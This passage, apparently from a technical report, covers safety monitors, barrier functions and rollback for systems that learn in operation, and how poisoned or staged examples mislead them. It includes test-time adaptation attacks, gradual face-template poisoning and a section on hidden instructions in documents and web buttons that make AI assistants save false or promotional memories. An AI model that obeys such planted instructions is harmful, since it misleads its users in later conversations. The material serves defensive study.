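Goodman and colleagues acknowledge that they can't directly measure the networks' accuracy on live data, because nobody labels the images. They use trust scores instead, such as the gap between the two highest category scores. They tested the design on images of rotated digits, not ships. A network trained on rotations of up to 10 degrees was 100% accurate on rotations between 10 and 20 degrees but only 22% accurate between 90 and 120. Retraining during operation helped when the rotation changed slowly but made no significant difference when it changed quickly. The boundary between slow and fast is unclear, because the "fast" test changed the rotation by 10 degrees per step and the "slow" test changed it by 5 to 20.

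### Restoring an earlier version

If a bad update passes the checks, the system can return to an earlier version, provided it has saved one. Saved versions of small models take little storage. A last layer with 10,000 weights takes 40 kilobytes at four bytes per weight, so a radio can store a thousand versions in 40 megabytes.

Suppose update 600 out of 1,000 was bad. Restoring version 599 removes its effect but also discards the 400 updates that followed. To keep the good ones, the software has to restore version 599 and repeat the later updates in order, which requires a record of the examples. Subtracting update 600's change generally isn't enough, because later updates started from the altered model. The software must also delete the bad example from any memory used for retraining, or the system will learn the same mistake again.

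Rollback can't reverse a collision, recall a transmission, or correct other machines that have already copied the bad record. The earlier version may also be wrong if the world has changed since it was saved. For this reason, the robot system FLAIR clears its memory after a large mismatch and builds a new model instead of returning to the one from before the damage.

### What waiting costs

Every check delays the benefit of an update. FLAIR's slower updates take about 225 milliseconds, in which a vehicle moving at 10 metres a second travels 2.25 metres. If a one-second check starts when the update finishes, the vehicle travels another 10 metres, for a total of 12.25 metres on the old model. Collecting five disagreements at the rate above would add at least 25 metres more.

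Halving the vehicle's speed to 5 metres a second while a check runs halves the distance it covers during the check and cuts its braking distance to a quarter. But an aircraft can't slow down indefinitely, and a radio facing a hostile radar can't slow the radar down. These systems may have to use an unchecked model or keep using one known to be wrong. In both cases, they need a limit on their actions that works without waiting for the learner.

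### The runtime monitor and the fallback controller

The usual arrangement is called the Simplex architecture. The learning controller proposes a command, and a runtime monitor predicts whether the system would still be safe after carrying it out. If not, a simpler fallback controller, verified beforehand, takes over until the system is safe again. The learning controller can be as complicated as its developers like, because the safety argument depends on the monitor and the fallback.

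The monitor has to act before the system reaches its limit. *Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025) defines a safety region and a smaller region inside it where the learner may operate. The fallback takes over at the edge of the smaller region, which leaves room for delays in computing, communication, sensing and the motors. Suppose a vehicle must stay within 1 metre of the centre of its lane and the fallback takes over at 0.8 metres. If the vehicle is drifting sideways at 0.5 metres a second, the fallback has 0.4 seconds to take effect. A wider margin allows longer delays but gives the learner less room to try things.

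Mao and colleagues require the fallback to keep the system inside the safety region, use only commands the machine can carry out, and return the system to the smaller region within a set time. The learner then takes over again. It also trains on the fallback's actions, which make up a larger share of each training batch the closer the system is to the limit. Otherwise, near-accidents would be too rare in the data for the learner to learn much from them.

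### The X-15 accident and later NASA flights

Aircraft designers faced these problems long before neural networks were common. The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew to the edge of space, where the air is so thin that control surfaces have almost no effect. The third X-15 had an adaptive controller, the MH-96, which adjusted the strength of its corrections in flight. It increased the strength until the control surfaces began to oscillate slightly, then reduced it. The MH-96 used a rule to update a few numbers, and had no stored examples or learned model of the aircraft.

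On 15 November 1967, Michael Adams flew this aircraft to about 81 kilometres. During the climb, an electrical disturbance traced to an onboard experiment degraded the controls and added to his workload. The aircraft's heading then drifted, and Adams apparently misread an instrument that could display either roll or sideslip. His corrections turned the aircraft further sideways until it entered a spin at about five times the speed of sound. It came out of the spin into an upside-down dive. The MH-96 then began a sustained pitch oscillation and did not reduce its corrections as the air grew denser. The aircraft broke up at about 19 kilometres, and Adams was killed.

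The accident board attributed the loss of control to the pilot's distraction, misinterpretation of the display and possible vertigo, combined with the electrical disturbance. The adaptive controller did not cause the heading error or the confusion over the instrument, but its later oscillation removed any remaining chance of recovering from the dive. The board recommended a heading display in the control room and medical screening of pilots for susceptibility to vertigo, neither of which concerned the update rule. A monitor that recognised the oscillation and switched to fixed settings might have helped, but nobody can be sure that the aircraft would have survived.

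In the 2000s, NASA flew a modified F-15 with a neural network that adjusted its weights during flight. Engineers imitated damage by freezing one of the horizontal tail surfaces, and the aircraft could return to its conventional control system. Adaptation generally improved control of pitch, but it also made the pilot and the controller prone to setting off oscillations in roll. The tests show why a way back to conventional control matters, since adaptation that improves control of one axis can worsen control of another. NASA later tested simpler adaptive controllers on an F/A-18.

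### Control barrier functions

A monitor needs a precise rule for when to intervene. A control barrier function provides one by assigning each state a number h, which is zero or more in the states that the system may occupy and negative in all unsafe ones. From every permitted state, at least one available command must satisfy

rate of change of h ≥ −γ × h

where γ is a positive number that the designer chooses. When h is large, it may fall quickly. As h approaches zero, the permitted rate of fall shrinks, and at zero h can't fall at all. If the system starts with h at zero or more and always uses commands that satisfy the condition, h never becomes negative. More general versions replace γ × h with another increasing function of h that is zero at zero.

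Consider a vehicle moving at speed v toward a wall at distance d, with brakes that can slow it by b metres per second every second. It needs v²/2b metres to stop, so a suitable barrier function is the distance left over:

h = d − v²/2b

The distance falls at rate v, and an acceleration u changes the speed, so h changes at a rate of −v(1 + u/b). Putting this into the condition and solving for u gives

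u ≤ b × (γh/v − 1)

If v is 10 metres a second, b is 5 and γ is 0.5, the stopping distance is 10 metres and the limits are as follows.

| Distance to the wall | h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 40 m | +5 m/s² |
| 30 m | 20 m | 0 |
| 20 m | 10 m | −2.5 m/s² (half braking) |
| 10 m | 0 | −5 m/s² (full braking) |

The software passes on the learner's command if it is within the limit and otherwise replaces it with the closest permitted command. In this example, full braking always satisfies the condition, so there is always a permitted command. The limit holds whatever the learner has learned. The calculation takes far less than a millisecond and must run at every control step, separately from the learner. If braking had to wait for a 225-millisecond update, the vehicle would need 12.25 metres to stop instead of 10.

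The guarantee fails if b is set higher than the brakes can achieve. Suppose the road is wet and the brakes achieve 4 instead of 5. The vehicle then needs 12.5 metres to stop, and if it starts braking at 10 metres, it hits the wall at about 4.5 metres a second. Fixing b at 3 would prevent this, but the vehicle would then brake earlier than necessary on dry roads. The system could learn b from experience, but then one misleading example could loosen the safety limit. Much recent research tries to make the limit adaptable while keeping the proof of safety.

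### A fallback that recalculates its model

*Runtime Learning Machine* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes a fallback controller for cases where conditions have changed too much for a fixed one to work. When the system leaves a safe region, the software uses the latest sensor readings to update a simplified physical model of the system's motion, then calculates a control rule that pulls the system back toward a point inside the region. A reinforcement-learning controller handles normal operation and trains on the fallback's corrections.

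They prove that the region in which the fallback operates lies within the safety limits, that the fallback's commands are physically possible, and that a measure of distance from the target shrinks by at least a fixed fraction at each step. The proof assumes that the sensors and computing hardware work and that the error in the physical model is locally Lipschitz, meaning that between nearby states the error changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between them. The designer needs a valid upper bound on that multiple.

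This assumption limits the claim that the system tolerates "unknown unknowns", because nobody can be certain that an unknown disturbance will stay within the bound. One test included a denial-of-service fault, a failure caused by delays in scheduling or communication, although the proof assumes that the operating system works correctly. The robot's success in that test is useful evidence, but it doesn't follow from the theorem.

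In a simulation of a pole balanced on a cart, with friction outside the range used in training, versions with a fixed fallback broke the safety limits and the new system did not. Cao and colleagues also tested a four-legged robot, which they trained in simulation to move at 0.6 metres a second. They then commanded the real robot to move at 0.35 metres a second. It learned over 20 runs of 15 seconds each and stayed within its limits on speed and body height in every run they sampled. In separate tests, it stayed within those limits when people kicked it, pushed it or dropped a payload of about 4 pounds on its back. These are too few runs to establish a low failure rate, but they show that the fallback can be computed fast enough for a real robot.

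### Checking a certificate only where the system is going

A barrier function for a complex machine may be a neural network, and proving that it satisfies the barrier condition in every possible state can take too long. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, check only the states that the system could reach soon. At each step, their monitor calculates a region that contains every state the system could reach within a set time, looks for violations of the condition there, and warns the system if it finds any.

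While the monitor gives no warning, the condition provably holds along the system's path for at least the chosen safety period, such as the time needed to stop. This guarantee requires that the predicted region contain the real path and that each check finish before the next observation. If observations arrive every 0.1 seconds, the prediction must extend 0.2 seconds beyond the safety period to cover the time for the current check and the next one.

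The test was a simulation of one satellite approaching another. Checking the whole state space took 50 seconds for a small network and had not finished after two hours for one with 8 layers of 16 neurons. The online checks took under 16 milliseconds a step on average. With the larger network, the monitor found violations in 5 simulated paths when it predicted 4 seconds ahead and in 164 when it predicted 20 seconds ahead. Longer predictions find more violations but may also cause false alarms about states the satellite would never have reached.

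The monitor needs only bounds on the controller's commands, not access to its weights, so in principle it can keep running while the controller learns. However, the proof holds only if every check meets the deadline, and an average check time under 16 milliseconds doesn't show that the slowest check meets it. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that checks can take longer near the edge of the safe region, where a late warning is most dangerous, and that a fail-safe may not always react in time.

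### A safety limit that adapts to wind

In *Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026), the barrier uses a small neural network that learns how a drone's measured motion differs from what the standard equations of motion predict, for example because of wind. The software estimates how wrong the network might be by comparing its recent predictions with what happened. If 90 of the last 100 errors were below some value, that value is roughly the 90% bound, although the method gives newer errors more weight. The controller then chooses a command that would be safe for any error up to the bound. When the network predicts poorly, the bound grows and the drone keeps further from obstacles.

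If the drone's state prediction stays within a bound with a certain probability, the error in the learned forces provably also stays within a wider bound that can be calculated. The proof requires the dynamics and the path to be Lipschitz, with known constants. The bound can be very cautious. In a simulation with a changing disturbance and one obstacle, it kept the robot an average of 2.62 metres from the obstacle's surface, compared with 0.36 metres for an approximate bound. A controller that allowed for the disturbance without learning it averaged 1.59 metres, so learning with the proved bound was more cautious than not learning.

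For the real flights, Pan and colleagues used the approximate bound. A 38-gram drone flew around two obstacles in a wind of 7.6 metres a second and had to stay at least a metre from each obstacle's centre. Two other adaptive controllers broke this limit about 53% of the time. The online versions of the new method broke it 0.38% or 1.43% of the time, depending on how much data the drone collected before it began to adapt. Over a 150-second flight, 1.43% is about two seconds. The cautious controller that did not learn broke the limit only 0.06% of the time, but stayed further from the obstacles.

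The method is clearly better than the other adaptive controllers here, but its "guarantee" is easy to misread. The error can exceed a 90% bound about one time in ten. The software recalculates the bound ten times a second, so some bounds will probably fail during a flight even if the method works as intended. The 90% figure is therefore not the probability that a whole flight is safe, although most failed bounds won't lead to a violation.

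### Repairing a certificate after an obstacle appears

Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, consider an obstacle that appears after deployment and stays. They build a new controller and barrier only for a box around the obstacle and keep the originals elsewhere. Their software first recalculates the barrier's last layer. If no suitable weights exist, it adjusts the controller too, and if that also fails, it retrains both inside the box.

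They prove that the combined system avoids both old and new obstacles if each barrier is valid in its own region and the barriers' values fit together where the system crosses between regions. They also prove that checking a finite grid of states is enough if each one satisfies the conditions with a sufficient margin. This margin comes from the Lipschitz constants, which limit how much can change between grid points. A separate perception system must already have located the obstacle correctly.

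In four simulated control problems, the repair succeeded for every obstacle, whereas retraining everything failed in most cases. The first obstacle, for which the software had no earlier repair to reuse, took between 50 and 932 seconds and was the slowest to handle in three of the four problems. Most later ones took between 11 and 86 seconds. Lv and colleagues also compared repair with shielding, in which a monitor overrides unsafe commands. With three obstacles in one of the problems, repair took 95.7 seconds of computing over 200 runs and shielding took 573.2. Repair therefore suits a lasting obstacle better, but the vehicle still needs a monitor or a safe stop while the repair is under way.

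The table shows each computing time and how far a vehicle moving at 10 metres a second would travel in that time. The times come from different hardware, so they indicate rough scale and don't rank the methods. Pan and colleagues ran their software on a laptop that sent commands to the drone by radio.

| Method | Computing time or interval | Distance at 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculated fallback (Cao and colleagues) | 10–40 ms per control rule | 0.1–0.4 m |
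| Online certificate check (Henzinger and colleagues) | Under 16 ms per step on average | Under 0.16 m |
| Adaptive barrier (Pan and colleagues) | New command every 10 ms | 0.1 m |
| | New error bound every 100 ms | 1 m |
| | New network every 500 ms | 5 m |
| Certificate repair (Lv and colleagues) | 10.9–932.3 s per obstacle | 109 m–9.3 km |

### Why a monitor can miss a wrong label

All four methods rely on correct information about the system's current state and about which states are unsafe. A monitor can compare a measured distance or speed with a limit, but it can't check a newly learned label this way. Suppose a vehicle learns from one example to label a grey shape on the road as a plastic bag. The next day it approaches a concrete block with similar features and labels it a bag. If the barrier function covers only objects labelled as obstacles, it leaves out the block, and the monitor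 allows the vehicle to drive into it even though everything except the label is correct.

To treat concrete blocks and plastic bags differently, the monitor needs evidence that doesn't come from the learned label. If it applied its distance limit to every object, the vehicle would stop for every bag. A radar echo would help, because concrete reflects much more strongly than thin plastic. If the camera and the radar each misjudge 5% of blocks independently, both are wrong for only 0.25% of blocks. But if half of the camera's errors have a cause that also causes radar errors, both are wrong for at least 2.5% of blocks.

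A check can easily count the learner's own output as independent evidence. In Goodman and colleagues' design, one trust score measures whether the network's answer matches the labels of the most similar training images. The software also adds confidently labelled live images to the training data. If it adds an image with the wrong label, the same wrong answer on similar images will later match that label and receive a higher trust score.

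A developer can reduce the danger by letting a new label take effect at once if it makes the vehicle more cautious, but requiring confirmation from another sensor or a person before a label removes an obstacle from the barrier function. The vehicle will then make some unnecessary stops, and someone can deliberately halt it by showing it a harmless object that it will learn to avoid.

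## How false and hostile examples mislead the learner

A decoy transmitter that imitates a friendly radar can fool a radio's signal classifier. If the classifier doesn't learn in use, the error ends when the decoy stops transmitting, but a classifier that does learn may store the decoy's signal under the friendly radar's label and go on mislabelling similar hostile signals long after the decoy has gone. The decoy's signal is a spoofed input in both cases, and it is also a poisoned example if the attacker sends it to influence what the classifier learns.

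Poisoning is harder to investigate than spoofing. Someone who examines a mislabelled signal may find nothing unusual about it, because the input that caused the error arrived earlier. The system may even have labelled that earlier input correctly.

### What an attacker can control

An attacker rarely controls every part of an example. Someone who transmits near a radio controls the input signal, but an operator may still supply the label. Someone who breaks into the labelling software controls the label but not the signal. An opponent in the field controls part of the result that the radio observes after it acts.

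False labels can do more damage than noisy inputs. Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Online AutoML*, tested five classifiers that update with every example, using traffic from a network of internet-connected devices. When they gave 40% of the training examples false labels, the accuracy of one classifier, Leveraging Bagging, fell from 89.8% to 19.1%. Adding random noise of up to 10% of each feature's range to 40% of the examples lowered its accuracy to 60.7%, but adding noise to every example did not lower it, so the results are erratic. An attacker who chose the noise deliberately might do more damage.

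Another classifier, the Hoeffding tree, had apparently learned nothing that false labels could spoil, since its precision and recall match those of a classifier that puts all traffic in the more common category. So although it stayed at 94.2% with 40% false labels, this isn't evidence that it resists them.

Nwokoye and colleagues also ran detectors that raise an alarm when a classifier's errors suggest that the world has changed. With the classifier Leveraging Bagging, one detector raised no alarms on clean data, 15 with 40% false labels and 24 with 40% noise. An attacker who set off such an alarm could cause a system to lose good data if it responds by clearing its memory, as the robot software FLAIR does after a large mismatch.

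An attacker who controls only the order of genuine examples can also mislead a fast learner. Suppose a radio predicts a delivery rate of 55 packets out of 100, has a gain of 0.8 and receives four true reports, two of 90 and two of 20. The prediction ends at 23 if the reports of 90 come first and at 87 if they come last. An attacker who can delay reports could choose between these outcomes without falsifying anything. If every report counted equally, the order would make no difference.

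### Staged reactions

A radio that learns from an opponent's reactions lets the opponent choose part of its training data. Suppose the radio tries a new jamming method on a hostile radar, and the radar stops transmitting. If the method works, the radar stops 90% of the time. If it doesn't, the radar still stops 10% of the time by coincidence. If the method had a 50% chance of working before the test, the silence raises that probability to 90%.

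Suppose the radar's operator switches it off half the time when the jamming would otherwise have had no visible effect. The radar then stops in 55% of the cases where the method is useless, so its silence raises the probability that the method works only to 62%. If the operator always switches it off in those cases, the probability falls slightly, to 47%. Repeating the test doesn't solve the problem. Two silences would raise the probability to about 99% if the operator never staged the reaction, but they leave it at 45% if the operator always does.

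The staged silence teaches the radio to rely on a useless method, and the radio may then choose that method when the outcome matters. The opponent can also hide a real effect by continuing to transmit after losing track of its target. That may be enough to make the radio drop a method that works, and if the radio always picks the method with the highest prediction, it may never try the dropped one again.

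Faking a reaction weakens the opponent's own defences, since a radar that is switched off can't track anything. A reaction is therefore better evidence when faking it would weaken them a lot. Switching a radar off for a second does little harm, but if the opponent lets an aircraft pass unchallenged, its radar has probably lost track of the aircraft. Independent measurements help for the same reason, provided the opponent doesn't control them too.

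In *Adversarial Deep Learning for Cognitive Radio Security* (2018), Shi, Sagduyu and colleagues describe a jammer that listens for a receiver's acknowledgements to learn when a transmission is likely to succeed. The transmitter defends itself by deliberately making some wrong choices, such as staying silent when the channel is free. It gives up some transmissions, but the jammer trains on misleading examples and times its jamming less well. The misled learner here is the attacker, but a legitimate radio that learns has the same weakness.

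*How Can a Cognitive Radar Mask Its Cognition?* (Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry, 2022) applies a similar idea to radar. An observer who watches how a radar responds to different manoeuvres may be able to work out its goal. The radar in the paper departs slightly from its best response to make the observer's estimate of that goal much less reliable. Both papers rest on theory and simulation. It is unclear whether anyone has used staged reactions to mislead a learning radio or radar in service.

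### The Distribution Invading Attack

Many test-time adaptation methods adapt to a whole batch of images at once, which lets an attacker affect how the network labels other people's images. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Distribution Invading Attack, which places a few hostile images in a batch so that the network gives another, untouched image a wrong label chosen by the attacker.

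The attack changes the mean and standard deviation that a normalisation layer computes over the batch. Suppose each of 200 images contributes one value to a channel, with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1. The layer converts a value of 7 to +1. If an attacker replaces ten of the images with ones that each contribute 26, the mean rises to 7 and the standard deviation to about 4.5. The layer then converts the same value of 7 to 0, so an image that showed the channel's pattern more strongly than average now appears average. The attacker adjusts the hostile images to shift many channels at once in the directions that produce the wanted label.

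On ImageNet-C, 5 hostile images out of 200 succeeded in 58–81% of trials, depending on the adaptation method. Ten succeeded in 93–99% of trials, and 20 succeeded in all of them. The attack needed more images on CIFAR-10-C, where 10 succeeded in only 23–26% of trials and 40 in 83–93%. With 20 hostile images, Wu and colleagues also raised the network's error rate on the genuine ImageNet-C images from 48% to 79%.

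The attacker in these experiments knows the network's current weights and can read every other image in the batch. Wu and colleagues suggest a malicious insider as an example, and acknowledge that others would find this information hard to get. The attacker doesn't need to know which adaptation method the network uses, though a mismatch can weaken the attack. For the methods that use training steps, making those steps five times as large reduced the success rate with five hostile images from 58–76% to 32–52%.

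Hostile images need not look strange. Wu and colleagues changed each pixel by at most 8 levels out of 255, which is almost invisible, and attacks using 32 such images still succeeded nearly every time. When they hid the attack in artificial snow, 20 images succeeded in 60–68% of trials, though they ran only 25 trials per method.

The effect may be brief. If a network recomputes its statistics for each batch, the hostile images stop affecting it when the next batch arrives. Methods that also take training steps carry some of the influence forward, but the success rates were measured only on images in the same batch as the hostile ones.

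### Poisoning through a surrogate model

Cong, He and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, measured how poisoned images affect a model's performance on later images. Their attacker knows which adaptation method the target uses and has data similar to the target's training data, but can't see its weights, structure or even its answers. The attacker trains a separate surrogate network and makes images that would disrupt the surrogate's adaptation. The attack works only if these images also disrupt the target.

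In their best-known result, ten hostile images lowered a network's accuracy from 76.20% to 41.83%. The network classified images from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, and used an adaptation method called DUA. This attack needed no surrogate because the hostile images were ordinary photographs with random noise added. DUA keeps running averages of the normalisation statistics and updates them after each image, so unusual images shift the averages directly.

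Much of the damage comes from DUA's settings. Its gain is about 0.1 for the first image and falls with each one toward a minimum of 0.005. Ten images therefore make up about 55% of the running averages if they are the first ten, but only about 5% if they arrive after the gain has reached its minimum. An attacker who submits ten images just after deployment has about eleven times as much influence as one who submits them late. A reset that restored the high starting gain would give attackers that early advantage again.

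The order of the images mattered in the experiments too. Cong and colleagues gave a network using DUA 500 hostile images and 500 genuine ones, and the genuine images all had the same kind of blur. Accuracy on blurred images was 66.17% when the hostile images came first and 44.43% when they came last. Genuine images gradually weakened the influence of the hostile ones, so an attacker who wants lasting damage has to keep sending hostile images.

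The surrogate did matter for the other methods. Against test-time training, which learns from rotated copies of each image, 100 hostile images lowered accuracy on blurred CIFAR-10 images from about 64% to 27%. Tent was harder to damage, as 40 batches of 200 hostile images (8,000 in all) lowered its accuracy by 12.53 percentage points on foggy images and 15.20 on low-contrast ones. Cong and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of weights each method changes, since test-time training updates a large part of the network and Tent updates only the normalisation layers.

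### Attacks under realistic access limits

*On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024) criticises Cong and colleagues' earlier surrogate attack for preparing all its images before adaptation begins. In the paper's own setting, the attacker mixes poisoned images into the stream as the network adapts. The attacker knows the network's starting weights, which may be public, but can't see other users' images. The paper describes Cong and colleagues' surrogate as trained on the target's own training data. This overstates how much inside knowledge the earlier attack needed, because for the CIFAR-10 targets Cong and colleagues chose surrogate data that did not overlap with the target's training data.

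The 2024 paper also changes the aim of the hostile images. Earlier attacks made the network as uncertain as possible. Iftee, Hasan and colleagues (2025) explain in *FedPoisonTTP* that an uncertain network may still give some probability to the correct category, so adaptation doesn't necessarily push it toward a wrong answer. The 2024 attack therefore also moves probability away from the correct category.

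Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation*, tested whether the 2024 attack could make the network mislabel only images that carry a chosen mark, such as a small patch, and treat all others normally. With half of each batch hostile, the original attack succeeded for only 7–9% of marked CIFAR-10-C images, and a version they modified for this goal succeeded for 23–61%. The 2024 attack was designed to lower accuracy in general or for a whole category, and these figures don't measure how well it does that.

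Their own attack, published in May 2026, has the same limits on access. The attacker uses the starting weights to prepare hostile images, practising on simulated batches of marked, hostile and ordinary images. The software prioritises mislabelling the marked images over keeping other predictions unchanged. When Nguyen and Nguyen added the two goals together instead, the success rate on CIFAR-10-C fell from 91% to 38%.

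With 100 hostile images in each batch of 200, the attack made the network give the chosen label to 79–96% of marked images on CIFAR-10-C and 88–97% on ImageNet-C. Without an attack, the network gave that label to at most 4% of marked images. When the hostile share varied between 10% and 50% but was usually near 10%, the success rate averaged about 38%. An outsider would find it difficult to supply half of everything a shared service processes, so 38% is probably a better guide to a realistic attack than 96%.

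Nguyen and Nguyen found that the network was more confident about the hostile images than about ordinary ones. Methods such as EATA and SAR skip images with uncertain predictions, so they would keep the hostile ones. The attack succeeded against both methods for at least 80% of marked CIFAR-10-C images.

| Attack | Dataset | Hostile inputs | Attacker's knowledge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution Invading Attack (Wu and colleagues) | ImageNet-C | 10 of 200 | Current weights and all other images in the batch | Chosen wrong label in 93–99% of trials |
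| Noisy images against DUA (Cong and colleagues) | CIFAR-100 | First 10 images | Adaptation method | Accuracy fell from 76% to 42% |
| Surrogate attack on test-time training (Cong and colleagues) | CIFAR-10-C, blurred | First 100 images | Adaptation method and similar training data | Accuracy fell from about 64% to 27% |
| 2024 attack, modified for marked images (Nguyen and Nguyen) | CIFAR-10-C | 100 of 200 | Starting weights | 23–61% of marked images |
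| Sample-wise targeted attack (Nguyen and Nguyen) | CIFAR-10-C | 100 of 200 | Starting weights | 79–96% of marked images |

All of these are laboratory results on public image collections. They show that the methods are vulnerable, but not how often anyone attacks them in deployed systems.

### Whether one hostile input is enough

The success rates above all come from attacks with more than one hostile image. Wu and colleagues also tested a single hostile image in a batch of 200, but the high success rates required at least five. In the normalisation layer example, one hostile image with a value of 26 would change the output for a value of 7 from +1 to about +0.5. That could reverse a close decision but would often leave a clear one unchanged. In DUA, the first image determines about a tenth of the running averages, so the harm from one image should usually be limited there too.

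Wu and colleagues point out that methods which adapt to each image separately avoid their attack, since one user's image never enters another's batch. MEMO also restores the original weights after each image, so a hostile image doesn't affect later ones. A network that processes one image at a time and keeps the weight changes is less protected, because a hostile image alone determines an entire training step.

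A single poisoned example is much more likely to mislead a system that stores it as a record and later relies on that record alone, as a nearest-neighbour classifier can. The attacker only has to get the record accepted, which requires no mathematics or knowledge of the model's weights.

### Face recognition that updates its template

Face-recognition systems store a template, a list of numbers computed from the owner's face. Because faces change, some systems update the template after a login. Apple's security documentation for Face ID, the face recognition on its phones, describes two kinds of update. In one, the phone may keep the new list of numbers after a successful match, if its quality is good enough, and use it for a limited number of further matches before discarding it.

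Face ID can also learn from a failure. If a face comes close to matching but fails, and the person immediately enters the passcode, the phone takes another image and adds it to the stored data. The phone discards this addition after a limited number of matches, or if the user stops matching against it. The documentation doesn't give the limits.

The passcode supplies evidence from outside the face-recognition system, whereas an update after a successful match relies on the system's own decision. But the passcode shows only that the person knows it, so a relative who knows the code and looks like the owner could teach the phone to accept a second face. The extra risk is small because that person can already unlock the phone with the code, although their face may keep working for a while after the owner changes the code.

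If a face recognition system updates itself after each match, an attacker can gradually get it to accept their face. Suppose faces lie along a line, with the owner at 0 and the attacker at 3, and the system accepts any face within 1 of a stored template. At first, it rejects the attacker's real face. But if it stores every accepted face as an extra template, the attacker can present an altered face at 1 and then another at 2, after which the system accepts their real face at 3. The owner can still log in and may not notice the attack.

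Suppose the system instead keeps a single template and moves it halfway toward each accepted face. The attacker needs four altered faces, at 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5, to bring the template to 2. The attacker's real face is now close enough to be accepted, but the owner's is not, so the owner would probably notice. A single template makes the attack slower and easier to detect than a growing collection does.

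Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic (2020) tested gradual poisoning of this kind in *Biometric Backdoors*. Their attacker could present altered faces to the camera but didn't know the owner's template or the acceptance limit. When the attacker knew the recognition network, the attack succeeded in over 70% of cases with fewer than ten attempts to add a poisoned face. When the attacker had to use a surrogate network, the success rate was about 15%.

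The experiments show that a template can gradually change to match an attacker, even when each step passes the normal check. They used research systems that update without supervision. Face ID differs from these systems because its additions expire and its cameras also measure depth. The experiments are not evidence that anyone has done this to a phone in use.

### A lasting entry in an assistant's memory

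Hidden instructions in a web page or document can make an AI assistant give one bad answer. If the assistant can save memories, the instructions may also make it save a record that affects later conversations. The attacker controls only the document, and the user needs to open or summarise it just once.

In February 2025, security researcher Johann Rehberger used Google's Gemini to show that a single hostile input can have a lasting effect. He asked it to summarise a document that contained hidden instructions. After he continued the conversation, Gemini saved false facts about him as long-term memories, including that he was 102 years old. Google rated both the likelihood and the impact of the attack as low. Gemini notified users when it saved a memory, so an attentive user could delete the false entry.

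When an assistant shares its memory among users, one user can poison it for the others. Dong and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Memory Injection Attack against LLM Agents*, studied software agents that save past tasks as examples for future ones. Their attacker only sent ordinary requests, worded so that the agent would write a misleading record. When another user asked about a similar subject, the agent could retrieve that record and follow it. The agents stored the intended record in over 95% of attempts.

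Storing a poisoned record doesn't guarantee that it will have an effect. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) found that such attacks worked much less well when the memory already contained legitimate records. A poisoned record competes with genuine ones for retrieval, much as a false record in a nearest-neighbour classifier loses influence when several neighbours vote. The danger is therefore greatest when the assistant is new or has nothing else stored on the subject.

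In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported that companies were hiding instructions behind website buttons that offer to summarise a page with AI. Clicking a button opened an assistant with a request already filled in, including an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. The researchers found more than 50 versions of the instruction from 31 companies. These were attempts in real use, but the count doesn't measure how many assistants saved the instruction or how many people received biased advice. The apparent aim was promotion, but the same method could plant a false medical or financial claim.

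### Attackers who watch the learner

An attacker can prepare all the poisoned examples in advance or choose each one after seeing how the learner responded to the last. Seeing the responses often helps the attacker a great deal, and it can't make the best possible attack less effective, because the attacker can always ignore them and follow the fixed plan.

In the face-recognition system with a single template, the attacker plans to present faces at 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5. The first moves the template to 0.5, but then the owner logs in and moves it back to 0.25. The planned face at 1.5 is now 1.25 away, so the system rejects it and all the later ones. An attacker who notices the rejection can try a face at 1.2 instead, which the system accepts, and continue from there. After one more step, the template is more than 1 away from the owner, and the system starts rejecting the owner's face.

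Watching the model helps an attacker because they can't fully predict how it will change. An attacker who knew the starting model and the update rule exactly, and who supplied every example, could calculate every later model in advance and would gain nothing by watching. But real systems also learn from genuine inputs, which an outsider can't foresee.

Iftee and colleagues describe an attacker who uses this kind of feedback against a group of devices that adapt separately and share their changes. A central server combines the changes and regularly sends every device a new model. The attacker controls one device and sees only these shared models. The attacker uses the last few to estimate how the other devices are changing the weights. If a weight has been rising by 0.05 per round and the attacker's own device caused 0.01 of that, the others probably account for 0.04. The attacker then predicts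 the next shared model from this estimate and designs poisoned inputs for it. When the real model arrives, the attacker compares it with the prediction and corrects the method for the next round.

The image experiments also suggest that an attacker with current information needs fewer hostile inputs. On ImageNet-C, Wu and colleagues' attacker sees the current weights and the other images, and succeeded in at least 93% of trials with 10 hostile images out of 200. Nguyen and Nguyen's attacker knows only the starting weights and used 100 out of 200 for a similar success rate. The comparison is rough because the second attacker also has to make the model mislabel several images at once and leave its other predictions nearly unchanged.

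A tester who replays a fixed set of poisoned examples therefore measures only the weaker kind of attack. A learner can pass that test because one genuine input happened to disrupt the sequence, and still fail against an attacker who watches its responses and adjusts. To test for the stronger kind, the tester needs to give the simulated attacker the same feedback a real one would have, such as a rejected login, a radar's visible response or a copy of each new model.

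## Limiting the influence of a single example

Developers can reduce the harm from poisoned examples by limiting how far any one example changes the model. But a true example sometimes needs to change the model a lot, and a poisoned one can look identical when it arrives. For instance, an unfamiliar signal may come from a new radar or from a decoy, and the signal alone may not show which.

The simplest limit is a cap on the error used in the update. With a gain of 0.8, a reading of 10 normally moves an estimate from 0 to 8. If the software treats any error larger than 2 as 2, one false reading, however extreme, moves the estimate by at most 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. But if the true value jumps from 0 to 10, the estimate also rises by only 1.6 per example, so it takes five examples to reach 8 instead of one.

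An attacker who sends five false readings of 10 gets the same result, because the cap applies equally to true and false readings. As with a low gain, the delay hardly matters if a sensor delivers a thousand readings a second, but it removes most of the benefit of learning if each example is a separate encounter with a lethal radar.

### Sustained poisoning

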